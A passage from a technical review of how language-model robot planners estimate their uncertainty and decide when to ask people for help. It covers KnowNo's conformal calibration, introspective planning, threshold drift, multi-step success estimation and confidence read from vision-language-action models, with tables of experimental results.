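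The 80% is also an average over all the sets of 19 cases that the builder might have collected. About one such set in 20 gives a cut-off that keeps the right option less than 64% of the time. Collecting more cases reduces this variation. KnowNo uses 400 and also makes the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guaranteed rate holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 cases collected. To guarantee an error rate of at most 15%, it calibrates at about 11%. Labelling 400 cases took the researchers about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and about four hours for tasks with several.

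The procedure works for any score, including LAP's product of token probability and feasibility, as long as calibration uses the same score as the robot.

### KnowNo against simpler rules

Ren and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, the large version of Google's model, and compared KnowNo with five other rules. Simple Set adds options in order of probability until their total exceeds the target. If the planner gives the right action for a plain request a probability of 0.78, a cut-off of 0.21 leaves one option, but Simple Set with an 80% target adds a second, so the robot asks a needless question. Ensemble Set works in the same way but replaces the probabilities with the share of 20 differently worded prompts in which the model picked each option. In Prompt Set, the model lists the possible options itself. In Binary, it labels its own plan "certain" or "uncertain". Under the fifth rule, the robot never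 asks for help.

In the simulated tabletop task, each method had 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity and a target of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. At some success rates, it needed up to 24 percentage points less help than Simple Set, with the largest savings on the most ambiguous instructions. Prompt Set did worst, with 35% task success on instructions about position. Ensemble Set did well at moderate success rates but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenes, none of its 20 prompts produced the right option, so that option scored zero and was left out of the set.

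The next table gives the results on physical robots. To compare how much help each method needed at the same success rate, the researchers first loosened Simple Set in simulation until its plans were right as often as KnowNo's.

| Robot and rule | Accepted error rate | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average options kept | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 25% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
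| Sorting arm, Simple Set | 42% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Sorting arm, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | – | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 15% | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 24% | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | – | 0 |

KnowNo lowered the rate of help by 14 percentage points on both robots, but a person still had to stay available. On the sorting arm, 92% of its trials included at least one question. Many questions were unavoidable because the researchers deliberately made the tasks ambiguous. For instance, the sorting prompt included only some of the foods the person liked. In another test with two arms, where every instruction was ambiguous, the robot asked in nine of ten trials and succeeded in nine.

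### One threshold for several steps

The sorting arm makes a decision for each item, so a threshold set for single decisions would protect the whole trial poorly. If the right option is in the set 90% of the time at each of three steps, and the misses are independent, it is in the set at all three steps only 73% of the time. The steps in a trial also aren't independent draws from the same distribution, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

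KnowNo therefore treats a whole sequence as one calibration case and scores it by the step where the right option had the lowest probability. If the right options for an egg, a carrot and a donut had probabilities of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.35, the sequence's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. KnowNo then ranks the scores as before to set the cut-off. At run time, the robot applies this cut-off separately at each step, without needing to know what comes later. All the right options stay in their sets exactly when the least probable of them does, so the guaranteed rate covers the whole sequence.

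The calibration sequences assume that every earlier action was right. This is true until the first miss, because the robot has done the right thing at every step up to then, alone or with help. After a miss, the assumption no longer matters because the trial already counts as a failure.

Some requests have several right answers. For example, if someone asks for a cola, either Coke or Pepsi is acceptable. In these cases, KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest probability. In a task with several steps, the person also has to choose the acceptable option that the planner ranked highest, so the robot lists the options from highest to lowest rank. Otherwise, the person's choice can lead the robot into a sequence that the calibration doesn't cover.

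### How often the robot can be wrong when it acts alone

A guarantee of "85% success" covers all cases together, including those where a person supplied the answer. An owner therefore can't assume from it that the robot is right in 85% of the cases where it acts without asking.

Of 100 requests in KnowNo's kitchen, the robot would ask about 67 and act alone on 33. An error rate of 15% allows 15 failures. If the right option is on the list in all 67 questions, and the person picks it every time, all 15 failures can fall among the 33 unaided actions. With ε for the error rate and h for the help rate,

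$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unaided}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-h} = \frac{0.15}{1-0.67} \approx 0.45$$

So under the guarantee alone, the robot could be wrong in up to about 45% of its unaided actions. The actual rate is lower if some of the failures were questions whose options didn't include the right one. With a 25% error rate and only 8% of trials free of questions, every unaided trial on the sorting arm could fail without breaking the guarantee.

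The guarantee is an average over all requests, so the robot can also fail often on one kind of request without breaking it. If 5% of requests involve the microwave, the robot could get all of them wrong and stay within its 15% error limit.

If the owner cares about unaided errors, the builder has to count them, for example by applying the threshold to 400 fresh labelled cases and checking only those where one option remains. If there are 132 such cases and the option is wrong in 9, the unaided error rate is about 7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 12%.

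The guaranteed success rate is for plans, and it applies to completed tasks only if the text describes the scene correctly and the robot's skills work. If skills succeed 86% of the time, as in KnowNo's kitchen, and skill failures are independent of planning failures, a guarantee of 85% correct plans means that about 73% of tasks are completed. The guarantee also depends on people answering the robot's questions truthfully and on new cases resembling the calibration cases.

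### Asking too often and acting too soon

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) measures unnecessary questions and unaided mistakes separately. The overask rate is the share of unambiguous requests on which the robot asks. The overstep rate is how often the robot is wrong or overconfident when it is certain. The unsafe rate is how often, across all cases, the robot is certain about an unsafe action. The paper also records how often the robot keeps exactly the options that fit the request. A robot told to bring a soda may be right to ask for help, but if it asks "Coke, Sprite or apple?", it has included an option that doesn't fit.

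Their planner uses worked examples from 400 tasks. For each task, the language model listed candidate actions, a person marked the valid ones, and the model then explained why they were valid. For a new request, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples and reasons in the same way. It can then either list the valid options itself or give letter probabilities for conformal prediction.

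The next table shows results with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, including some with safety risks. Success means that the right action was among the options kept. The two conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%.

| Method | Success | Help rate | Overask | Overstep | Unsafe | Exact options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Model writes a list, no stored examples | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 2.5% | 73.5% |
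| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 1.5% | 58.0% |
| Introspective, written list | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 93.0% |

KnowNo met its target almost exactly, but it asked a question on about half of the requests that needed none and overstepped in about a third of the cases where it was certain. Based on its success and help rates alone, up to 69% of its unaided actions could have been wrong, about twice the measured overstep rate. The true rate of wrong actions may be lower than the overstep rate, which seems to include guesses that happened to be right. In a related test with GPT-3.5, the Auto-CoT method overstepped in 39% of all cases but missed the user's intent in only 28.5%.

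The unsafe rates are too close to rank the methods. They correspond to two, five, three and one cases out of 200.

The written list beat conformal prediction with the same stored examples on every measure except the help rate. Conformal prediction's 85% target explains part of the gap in success, because it lets the threshold drop the right option in some cases. But the written list was also exactly right far more often, which suggests that the letter probabilities, read after a passage of reasoning, had lost information that the planner could express in words.

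The written list has no guarantee, which mattered when GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was used. Without stored examples, the list's success rate fell from 82.5% to 69.5%. KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, kept its success rate at 84.5% by asking for help more often, with its help rate rising from 77.5% to 94%.

To try to get both benefits, a builder could have the planner write its list several times, score each option by the share of lists that include it, and set the threshold with conformal prediction. But an option that never appears would score zero, the same problem that affected Ensemble Set. The stored examples also cost money. On a similar set of tasks, the introspective planner with a written list cost $9.80 to run, compared with $4.80 for KnowNo.

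### The person who answers

KnowNo's guarantee depends on a person picking the right option whenever it is listed and otherwise stopping the robot. At a help rate of 67%, someone who answers one question in 20 wrongly can add as much as 3.4 percentage points to the error rate, so a guaranteed maximum of 15% becomes about 18%. A person who has already answered dozens of questions that day may pick the first option without reading the rest.

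Asking a person to choose from the list could be dangerous when it includes a harmful action. Liang and colleagues separately tested only safety-critical requests, such as heating food when one of the bowls is metal. With KnowNo, 64% of the prediction sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 6% of the introspective planner's written lists. The robot asked for help in 78% of the KnowNo cases, so the person was often the last safeguard. A separate safety check should therefore remove unsafe options, such as the metal bowl, before the robot asks the person. But if the check removes options after calibration, it can also remove the right one, so the builder should include the check when scoring the calibration cases.

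The wording of the question matters too. KnowNo turns its options into ordinary language, so a choice between two plates for the peanut butter becomes "Do you like peanut butter or not?" The reworded question is easier to answer, but the person no longer sees which actions the robot is considering.

Other systems try to resolve the uncertainty before asking a person. In *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, a second language model answers the same multiple-choice question whenever the first leaves several options. The system keeps only the options that both models kept, and asks a person if more than one remains. This reduces the number of questions but weakens the guarantee unless each model uses a stricter threshold. If each model's set misses the right option in up to 10% of cases, the options they share can miss it in up to 20%. With several robots,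 *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) first has the team plan again in a different order, which can shrink the sets, and asks a person only if that fails.

In both systems, the person can also halt the work. Halting is right when no option is acceptable, but it should still count as a failure in the robot's record because the task was not completed. Otherwise, a robot could appear reliable by getting people to cancel its difficult tasks.

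If the only option left in the set is "an option not listed here", the robot should stop and ask an open question, because the set has one member but no action to carry out.

### When a threshold goes out of date

A threshold applies to one planner in one setting. The ranking argument fails when new cases no longer resemble the old ones, which can happen when the robot moves to another home. For example, three quarters of the requests in the first home might be clear and a quarter ambiguous. If the right option stays in the set for 95% of the clear requests and 60% of the ambiguous ones, it stays in for 86% overall. In a second home, where half of the requests are ambiguous, the same planner and threshold would keep it in for only 78%.

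A new prompt can do similar damage even if the tasks stay the same. In the example with 19 cases, the cut-off of 0.21 keeps the right option in 16 of them. If a revised prompt lowers the probability of every right option by 0.10, the same cut-off keeps it in only 14. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing only the settings used to run a language model can alter the scores and break the calibration. It recommends treating those settings as part of the experiment.

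Replacing the model can have a larger effect. A reasoning model that gives one bowl a probability of 0.99 will never leave two options above the old cut-off of 0.21, so a robot that still uses that cut-off stops asking. Recalibration fixes the error rate, but it can make the robot ask far more often, which the owner may not like. If the new model is confidently wrong in 5 of the 19 calibration cases, the 16th smallest score comes from one of its mistakes, and the cut-off drops to 0.01 or lower, so the robot keeps many unlikely options.

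Liang and colleagues tested planners on three altered sets of household tasks, one with only clear instructions, one with only ambiguous ones, and one with new objects and instructions. KnowNo's target was still 85%.

| Test | KnowNo, GPT-3.5: success (help) | KnowNo, GPT-4: success (help) | Introspective written list, GPT-4: success (help) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 83.0% (74.5%) | 83.0% (72.0%) | 99.5% (68.5%) |
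| Only clear | 90.5% (67.0%) | 95.0% (36.5%) | 98.5% (1.0%) |
| Only ambiguous | 84.5% (86.5%) | 93.5% (85.5%) | 98.5% (90.5%) |
| New objects and instructions | 80.0% (86.0%) | 85.0% (61.0%) | 92.0% (65.0%) |

With GPT-3.5, KnowNo fell five percentage points short of its target on the new scenes, but there were only 100 scenes, and the 95% interval of 71% to 87% includes the target. The other two tests are hard to interpret. With GPT-4, KnowNo did better on both the clear and the ambiguous instructions than on the original mix of the two, so the sets must differ in more than ambiguity. The introspective planner performed well under all the changes, but the comparison includes only its written lists, which don't use a threshold that could become outdated. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether better reasoning protects a conformal guarantee.

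The repair depends on what changed.

| Change | What it alters | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| New home or owner | The mix of requests, objects and intentions | Label fresh cases from that home |
| New camera or detector | The description of the scene and the errors in it | Photograph scenes with the new camera, and mark the right action by looking at the real scene |
| New prompt, settings or model | The options and their probabilities | Run the old requests again, label the new options and recompute the threshold |

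The second repair matters even if the camera never changes. When the calibration text comes from the robot's own detector and the labels come from the real kitchen, the scores reflect the detector's mistakes, which a calibration set with perfect object lists would leave out.

When fresh cases are hard to get, the builder can add a safety margin to the threshold. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a control policy can invalidate a conformal guarantee, and makes the threshold robust to the resulting change in the scores. In the example above, a builder who knows that no score will rise by more than 0.10 can raise the threshold from 0.79 to 0.89. Options then stay in the set if their probability is at least 0.11, and the set again contains the right option in 16 of the 19 cases. However, the 0.10 is hard to know in advance,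 and too large a margin makes the robot ask unnecessary questions again.

Other methods adjust the threshold continuously, keeping more options each time the set misses the right one. They require the robot to find out which option was right even when it acted without asking for help, but people don't always report mistakes.

Checking the threshold on 50 new cases can show when it needs attention. If it still keeps the right option 80% of the time, it should do so in about 40 of those cases. There would be only about a 1.4% chance of it doing so in 33 or fewer.

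### Acting, asking or learning

Asking what a person wants doesn't help when the robot lacks the skill for the task, so *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* adds a third response for this case. The robot's learned policy proposes ten possible movements, and a world model, trained to predict what the cameras would show next, forecasts the result of each. A vision-language model describes each forecast in words, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin", and groups the descriptions that mean the same thing. It then chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above".

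If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the person what they want. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over the arm and correct its movements, and the corrections later serve as training data. KnowNo's options are sentences rather than movements, and the robot's skills may not be able to carry them out.

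The system also calibrates on the least probable acceptable option, whereas KnowNo uses the most probable one. This is meant to keep every option that fits an ambiguous request so that the person can choose among them.

The researchers found that plain scores were overconfident when the policy could do only one of the things the person might want. They therefore had the model first list the possible intentions θ with their probabilities, then score the options under each:

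$$P(\text{option}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{option} \mid \theta) \, P(\theta)$$

In one task, the person asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten available movements lead to the right-hand hole. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to the person being right-handed and 0.15 to their being left-handed. It gives the right-hand hole 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, with the rest going to "none of the above". The combined probability of "none" is 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.185. If asked directly, the model would probably assign "none" a much lower probability, because every movement leads to the same hole.

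The calibration set had 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, and the target was 85%. With so few cases, the true rate is typically about four percentage points above or below the target. The next table shows results for a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins after an ambiguous instruction, with 20 trials per row.

| System | Right action | Rightly asked for help | Wrong action | Needless help |
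|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach without calibration | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| The same after retraining | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Calibrating the model's confidence and letting the robot ask questions reduced wrong actions from eight to two. Retraining then raised the success rate but doubled wrong actions to four, because the robot no longer asked for help with movements in any of these trials. The two extra wrong actions could be due to chance, but an owner who looked only at the success rate would miss them.

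Retraining changes the available movements, so the researchers recalibrate afterward. The guarantee also assumes that the world model's forecasts match what would really happen and the descriptions are accurate. If the forecast shows the cup landing in the bin but the real gripper drops it, the calibration doesn't count the failure.

### Setting the threshold from whole trials

The most direct way to account for physical failures, such as dropped cups, is to calibrate on actual outcomes. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation for models that output motor commands. The robot retrieves expert demonstrations from similar situations and uses them as context for its next movement. A small network is trained to predict how far the robot's movement will be from an expert's. If the prediction is above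 a threshold, an expert supplies the movement for that step.

The researchers choose the threshold as follows:

1. Pick ten candidate thresholds in advance.
2. Run 200 complete trials with each, including the expert's help, and count the failures F.
3. Calculate how likely F or fewer failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly the highest rate the owner accepts.
4. Accept the threshold if that probability is at most 0.005.
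5. Among the accepted thresholds, use the one that needs the least help.

The probability in the third step comes from the binomial distribution:

$$p = P(B \le F), \quad B \sim \text{Binomial}(200, \varepsilon)$$

The limit of 0.005 is 0.05 divided by ten, because testing ten thresholds gives ten chances for a bad one to pass by luck. If the accepted failure rate is 20%, a threshold passes with at most 25 failures in 200 trials. With 30 failures, the observed failure rate is 15%, but that isn't strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 20%.

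This procedure doesn't need anyone to label the right option, and it doesn't assume that the robot's skills or the expert's help are perfect. If the gripper slips or the expert makes a mistake during a calibration trial, the procedure counts the failure. The expert in these tests was another trained policy, so the tests don't include human inattention. As with KnowNo, the result covers actions taken with and without help combined.

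Using the π0-FAST model, the researchers compared four ways of deciding when to ask for help and averaged the results over four groups of tasks. The random rule received the same amount of help as the trained predictor, and the procedure above set a separate threshold for each of the other two.

| When the robot asks | Task success | Steps with expert help |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
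| When the scene looks unlike the retrieved examples | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the model's action probabilities are spread out | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When the trained predictor expects a large gap | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Asking for help at random added less than three points, so most of the improvement came from asking at the right moments. The spread of the model's probabilities was a useful signal, but a robot relying on it needed more help and still succeeded less often.

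Across three models and four groups of tasks, the system met its success target in 11 of 12 settings. The one miss was 78.9% against a target of 80%. However, to pass the test for an 80% target, the robot has to succeed in at least 87.5% of the calibration trials at a given threshold. In the evaluation, the three groups of tasks with that target reached 83.2%, 78.9% and 83.1%. By the same calculation, success rates in 11 of the 12 settings were lower in evaluation than they must have been in calibration. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent drop. The calibration trials may have been easier than the evaluation trials. If so, the robot met most of its targets because the test was strict, and little margin was left.

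Liu and colleagues also let the robot add the expert's corrections to its store of demonstrations. The model's weights stay the same, but the robot now retrieves different examples and moves differently, so the guarantee for the old threshold no longer holds. After each update, they run new calibration trials and choose a new threshold. They divide the permitted 5% chance of a bad threshold among all the rounds, which makes each test stricter. In their experiments, the robot succeeded more often and needed less help over the rounds.

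In simulation, this recalibration takes modest computing time. On hardware, testing ten thresholds with 200 trials each takes 2,000 trials after every update. The automated arm that ran about 850 trials in a day would need more than two days for that, and a kitchen robot would need much longer. A builder can run fewer trials and accept more questions from the robot. Cutting the calibration trials per threshold from 400 to 50 raised the share of steps where the robot needed expert help from 46% to 55%, while its success rate stayed at about 72%.

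## Estimating success during a task of many steps

To heat soup in a microwave, a robot has to open the door, pick up the bowl, put it inside and close the door, and a failure at any step can ruin the task. KnowNo handles this by setting one threshold for a whole sequence of decisions, and Liu and colleagues handle it by calibrating on complete trials. Neither method gives the owner an estimate of how likely the robot is to finish the task it has started. Multiplying the confidences of the individual steps can give a badly wrong estimate, even if every one of them is perfectly calibrated.

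### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated task

Multiplying calibrated confidences in each step can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two-step task is decided by one toss of a fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the true probability that the task succeeds is 0.5. In another version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the steps never succeed together, so the true probability is 0.

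In a kitchen task, success at one step can make success at another more or less likely. A wet bowl is hard to lift and hard to set down, so those two steps tend to fail together. But a grip from above might lift the bowl reliably and leave no room for the robot's hand inside the microwave. If a grip from the side fits but slips more often, success at lifting makes failure at placing more likely.

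For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the correlation ρ between their outcomes determines the answer:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the coin example, the true probability of success is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. This gives 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. Multiplying the steps' probabilities causes less error when both steps are reliable. If each works 90% of the time, the product is 0.81 and the true probability must be between 0.80 and 0.90. The error can be much larger in longer tasks. With ten such steps, the product is 0.35, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.90.

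Multiplication gives the right answer if each factor is the probability that a step works given that all the earlier ones worked. The product is 0.5 × 1 in the first coin example and 0.5 × 0 in the second. A planner that rates each step separately doesn't provide these conditional probabilities.

When steps tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying their average success rates underestimates the chance that all of them succeed, which makes a robot more cautious than it needs to be. Lin and colleagues found this underestimate in ALFWorld, the text-only simulated household, for both models they tested there, when the task ran for more than a few steps. In chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions.

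When the product of a planner's step confidences is much too high, the cause is usually overconfidence in the individual steps. If a planner assigns 0.95 to each of ten independent steps that actually succeed 90% of the time, the product is 0.60 but the true probability of completing the task is 0.35, so an error of five percentage points per step becomes an error of 25 points for the task.

### When the robot can try again

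Multiplying step probabilities also assumes that one failed step ruins the task. A robot that misses the bowl can often reach for it again. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and the robot has one retry, its chance of getting the bowl is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, provided the attempts are independent.

Repeated attempts at a step are often not independent. Suppose a bowl is too slippery for the gripper in 10% of kitchens, and the robot's first attempt succeeds 80% of the time across all kitchens. The robot then succeeds on 89% of first attempts in the other kitchens. If retries there succeed equally often, allowing one retry raises the overall chance of success to only about 89%, compared with 96% if all attempts were independent. Some failures also rule out a retry, for example if the bowl breaks.

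Lin and colleagues also consider counting a step as successful if the task can still be completed afterwards. A missed grasp would then count as a success and a broken bowl as a failure. Under this definition, the task succeeds exactly when every step does, even with retries. But the robot usually can't observe whether the task is still possible, so labeling a step, which was easy before, now requires answering the same question the robot was trying to answer.

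### Checking confidence at several points

A more direct approach is to ask for the probability that the whole task will succeed, and to ask again as the task proceeds. Lin and colleagues test such estimates at a series of checkpoints, comparing the agent's confidence at each one with the final outcomes of the runs that reached it.

Combining the checkpoints can hide errors. In this invented example, the agent states a confidence of 0.80 at both checkpoints, and the 20 runs in the second row are also in the first.

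| Checkpoint | Runs still going | Eventually succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 100 | 84 | 0.84 |
| After step 20 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Combined | 120 | 96 | 0.80 |

The agent's confidence looks perfectly calibrated when all steps are combined, but it is 20 points too high after step 20. The easy runs have finished by then, leaving mostly difficult ones. Only 20 runs remain, so the calibration estimate for these late steps is also the least certain.

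The researchers found this kind of hidden late overconfidence in tests of four models with up to 50 steps per run. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. These were software agents, so the tests didn't cover dropped objects or faulty cameras. A robot builder can still compare a confidence score against the same baseline, since a score that can't beat it isn't worth the extra computation.

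Even a well-calibrated estimate isn't enough to decide whether the robot should stop. Lin and colleagues note that two runs can have the same risk of failure but differ in how easily someone could undo the damage. A robot with a 30% chance of failure might reasonably continue if the likely mistake is leaving the microwave door open, but not if it is about to carry hot soup over a carpet.

### Planning long household tasks

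Current planners still fail many long tasks. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners on seven tasks in Habitat, Meta's home simulator. One task was to turn off the bedroom lights and bring a full jug of water to the living room. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the same library of skills.

The researchers varied the robot's initial memory of the home, which could be accurate, incomplete or outdated. They also varied the home itself by hiding objects in closed furniture, removing them, replacing them with acceptable substitutes or adding distracting objects. Each planner attempted each of the 90 resulting combinations of task, memory and home five times, for 1,350 attempts in total.

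The planners were adapted from earlier systems. ReAct chooses one skill at a time and looks at the result before choosing the next. In VLM-TAMP, the model writes intermediate goals and a symbolic planner finds skills to reach them. Tru-POMDP keeps a weighted set of guesses about what the person wants and where unseen objects are, and searches for actions that work well across those guesses.

The table gives the share of attempts that met every requirement and the average share of requirements met. The last three columns give a score that also penalises the robot for using more actions than a person did. A score of 1 means the robot met every requirement without extra actions.

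| Planner | Full success | Requirements met | Accurate memory | Incomplete memory | Outdated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 45% | 72% | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| VLM-TAMP | 32% | 51% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Tru-POMDP | 33% | 56% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Tru-POMDP represents uncertainty most explicitly, but it succeeded less often than ReAct. In 17.8% of its attempts, it failed to produce a usable guess about the goal and stopped before acting. Tru-POMDP and VLM-TAMP both scored higher with outdated memory than with accurate memory. Muriki and colleagues suggest that conflicts between memory and observation may have prompted useful exploration, but they didn't establish this.

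Hidden objects lowered every planner's score, and ReAct's fell the most, by 18.8 points. When an object was missing altogether, ReAct sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched. The scoring ignored requirements that needed the missing object, so the robot could still succeed by giving up on them and meeting the rest.

The study didn't record confidence, but the planners' failures show which errors a confidence estimate would need to detect. Each planner left out a required action, such as turning off a lamp, in 20% to 33% of its attempts. Multiplying the confidences of the steps can't detect this, because the planner assigns no confidence to a step it omits. VLM-TAMP sometimes reached the end of its list of skills with requirements still unmet. Every action on such a list could succeed, and the product of their confidences could be close to 1, even though the task was incomplete.

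ReAct's results also show that individual step failures can be misleading about whether a task will succeed. ReAct had the highest success rate, even though in 46% of its attempts it tried at least one action before the action's preconditions were met, such as picking up an object that was out of reach. These figures don't separately measure failed grasps or other motor errors, so a physical robot would probably do worse than they suggest.

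### Reading confidence from motor commands

A builder can estimate how likely a movement is to succeed by looking at the model that controls the arm. In many robots this is now a vision-language-action model, which can issue hundreds of motor commands in one task. Its confidence could help estimate the execution term discussed earlier, the chance that a skill works when the planner has chosen the right action.

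OpenVLA, an open model, represents movements as tokens. Each command has seven parts, six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each part into small intervals and gives each interval its own token. It predicts seven tokens, much as a language model predicts words, and software converts them into a movement.

Zollo and Zemel use the average probability of the selected tokens as the model's confidence. If a command has seven tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the average is 0.87. Their product, the probability of the exact command, is only 0.36. Neither number is defined as the probability that the task will succeed. For example, if an arm can pass a cup equally well on the left or the right, the model may split its probability between the two directions.

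*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. While an empty gripper moves through the air, it usually doesn't matter whether it is open or closed. A model that learned from people who opened and closed it at random will be uncertain about whether to open or close it, but that uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the task will succeed.

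Other models don't provide such probabilities. Physical Intelligence's π0 (pi-zero) uses flow matching, which gradually transforms random numbers into a continuous movement without selecting from a list of tokens. A related model, π0-FAST, produces tokens, but each one helps encode a whole stretch of movement, so its probability can't be assigned to the gripper or to any one direction of motion.

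### How well action probabilities predict success

Zollo and Zemel tested four token-based models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used four groups of ten tasks and ran each task from 50 starting positions. They tested 22 combinations of model and task group, including some with compressed versions of OpenVLA. The table shows the results for six of these combinations, using the model's confidence before the first movement. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the Brier score a model would get if its confidence always equaled its success rate.

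| Model and task group | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 93.2% | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.063 |

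OpenVLA was better calibrated on tasks it did well. On LIBERO-10, a group of long tasks, it failed almost half the time and its calibration was by far its worst. MolmoAct showed a similar pattern, but UniVLA and NORA didn't follow it consistently. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial trials, so nearly all its calibration error there must be underconfidence.

In all 22 combinations, the constant has a better Brier score than the model's confidence. The comparison favours the constant, because the constant uses the success rate of the same trials and the model's confidence was not corrected. Still, the result shows that an uncorrected action probability can add little to a record of past successes.

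For each task, Zollo and Zemel had GPT-4o-mini write 20 versions of the instruction with the same meaning, and averaged the robot model's confidence across them. The robot followed only the original instruction. Averaging reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The benefit was much smaller for NORA and UniVLA, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly, from 0.113 to 0.114.

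The averaged confidence also partly reflects movements the robot doesn't make. OpenVLA's first arm movement was identical for the original and reworded instructions in only 10% to 43% of comparisons, depending on the task group. Most of the differences were small, and the gripper command almost always matched.

### Confidence while the arm is moving

Zollo and Zemel tested whether success becomes easier to predict once the robot has started a task, using two versions of OpenVLA on three groups of tasks. In all six settings, calibration improved until about halfway through the attempt, then levelled off or got worse. UniVLA's calibration also improved at first and later got worse.

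The late deterioration may occur because the probability of an action measures the model's certainty about what to do next, rather than the robot's chance of completing the task. For example, after the robot has knocked over a bottle, its chance of success may be close to zero, but the model can still be confident about the next movement.

Averaging all the confidences so far improved the Brier score throughout the attempt but generally made ECE worse. Failed attempts tended to have lower averages than successful ones, which made the averages more useful for ranking attempts. But the averages varied little and remained far too high for many failed attempts.

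The researchers also tried a rule for stopping the robot in a task where it had to put a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would stop if its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its gripper was near or touching an object. In one attempt, the rule would have stopped the robot before it reached a bottle that it later knocked over. In another, the confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp, but the robot went on to succeed. The study didn't measure how often the rule would help.

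A real robot would also need another way to judge its progress, because the study measured progress as a percentage of the attempt's total length, which is unknown until the attempt ends.

### Learning the chance of success from later moments

Developers can train a separate network to predict a task's outcome from what has happened so far. SAFE, a failure detector that Gu and colleagues published in 2025, does this using the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. It learns from attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures.

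The usual training method gives every moment of an attempt the same label. If the robot succeeds, its first movement, a clumsy grasp and the final placement all count as examples of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. It trains the estimate at each moment to match the estimate at the next one, and only the last estimate to match the outcome. For an attempt with T moments, the loss is

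$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - y\big)^2$$

Here hₜ is the record of the attempt up to time t, f is the estimated chance of success, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training adjusts the earlier estimate while holding the later one fixed.

Suppose a robot sometimes lifts the bowl by its rim, and only 30% of those attempts succeed. If one such attempt gets the bowl to the microwave, ordinary training would label the moment before that grip as a success. Temporal-difference learning would move the estimate for that moment towards 0.3, the success rate across all attempts with that grip.

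The result is a value function, like the ones SayCan uses to judge whether a skill will work. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that when the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value function is the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score at every moment.

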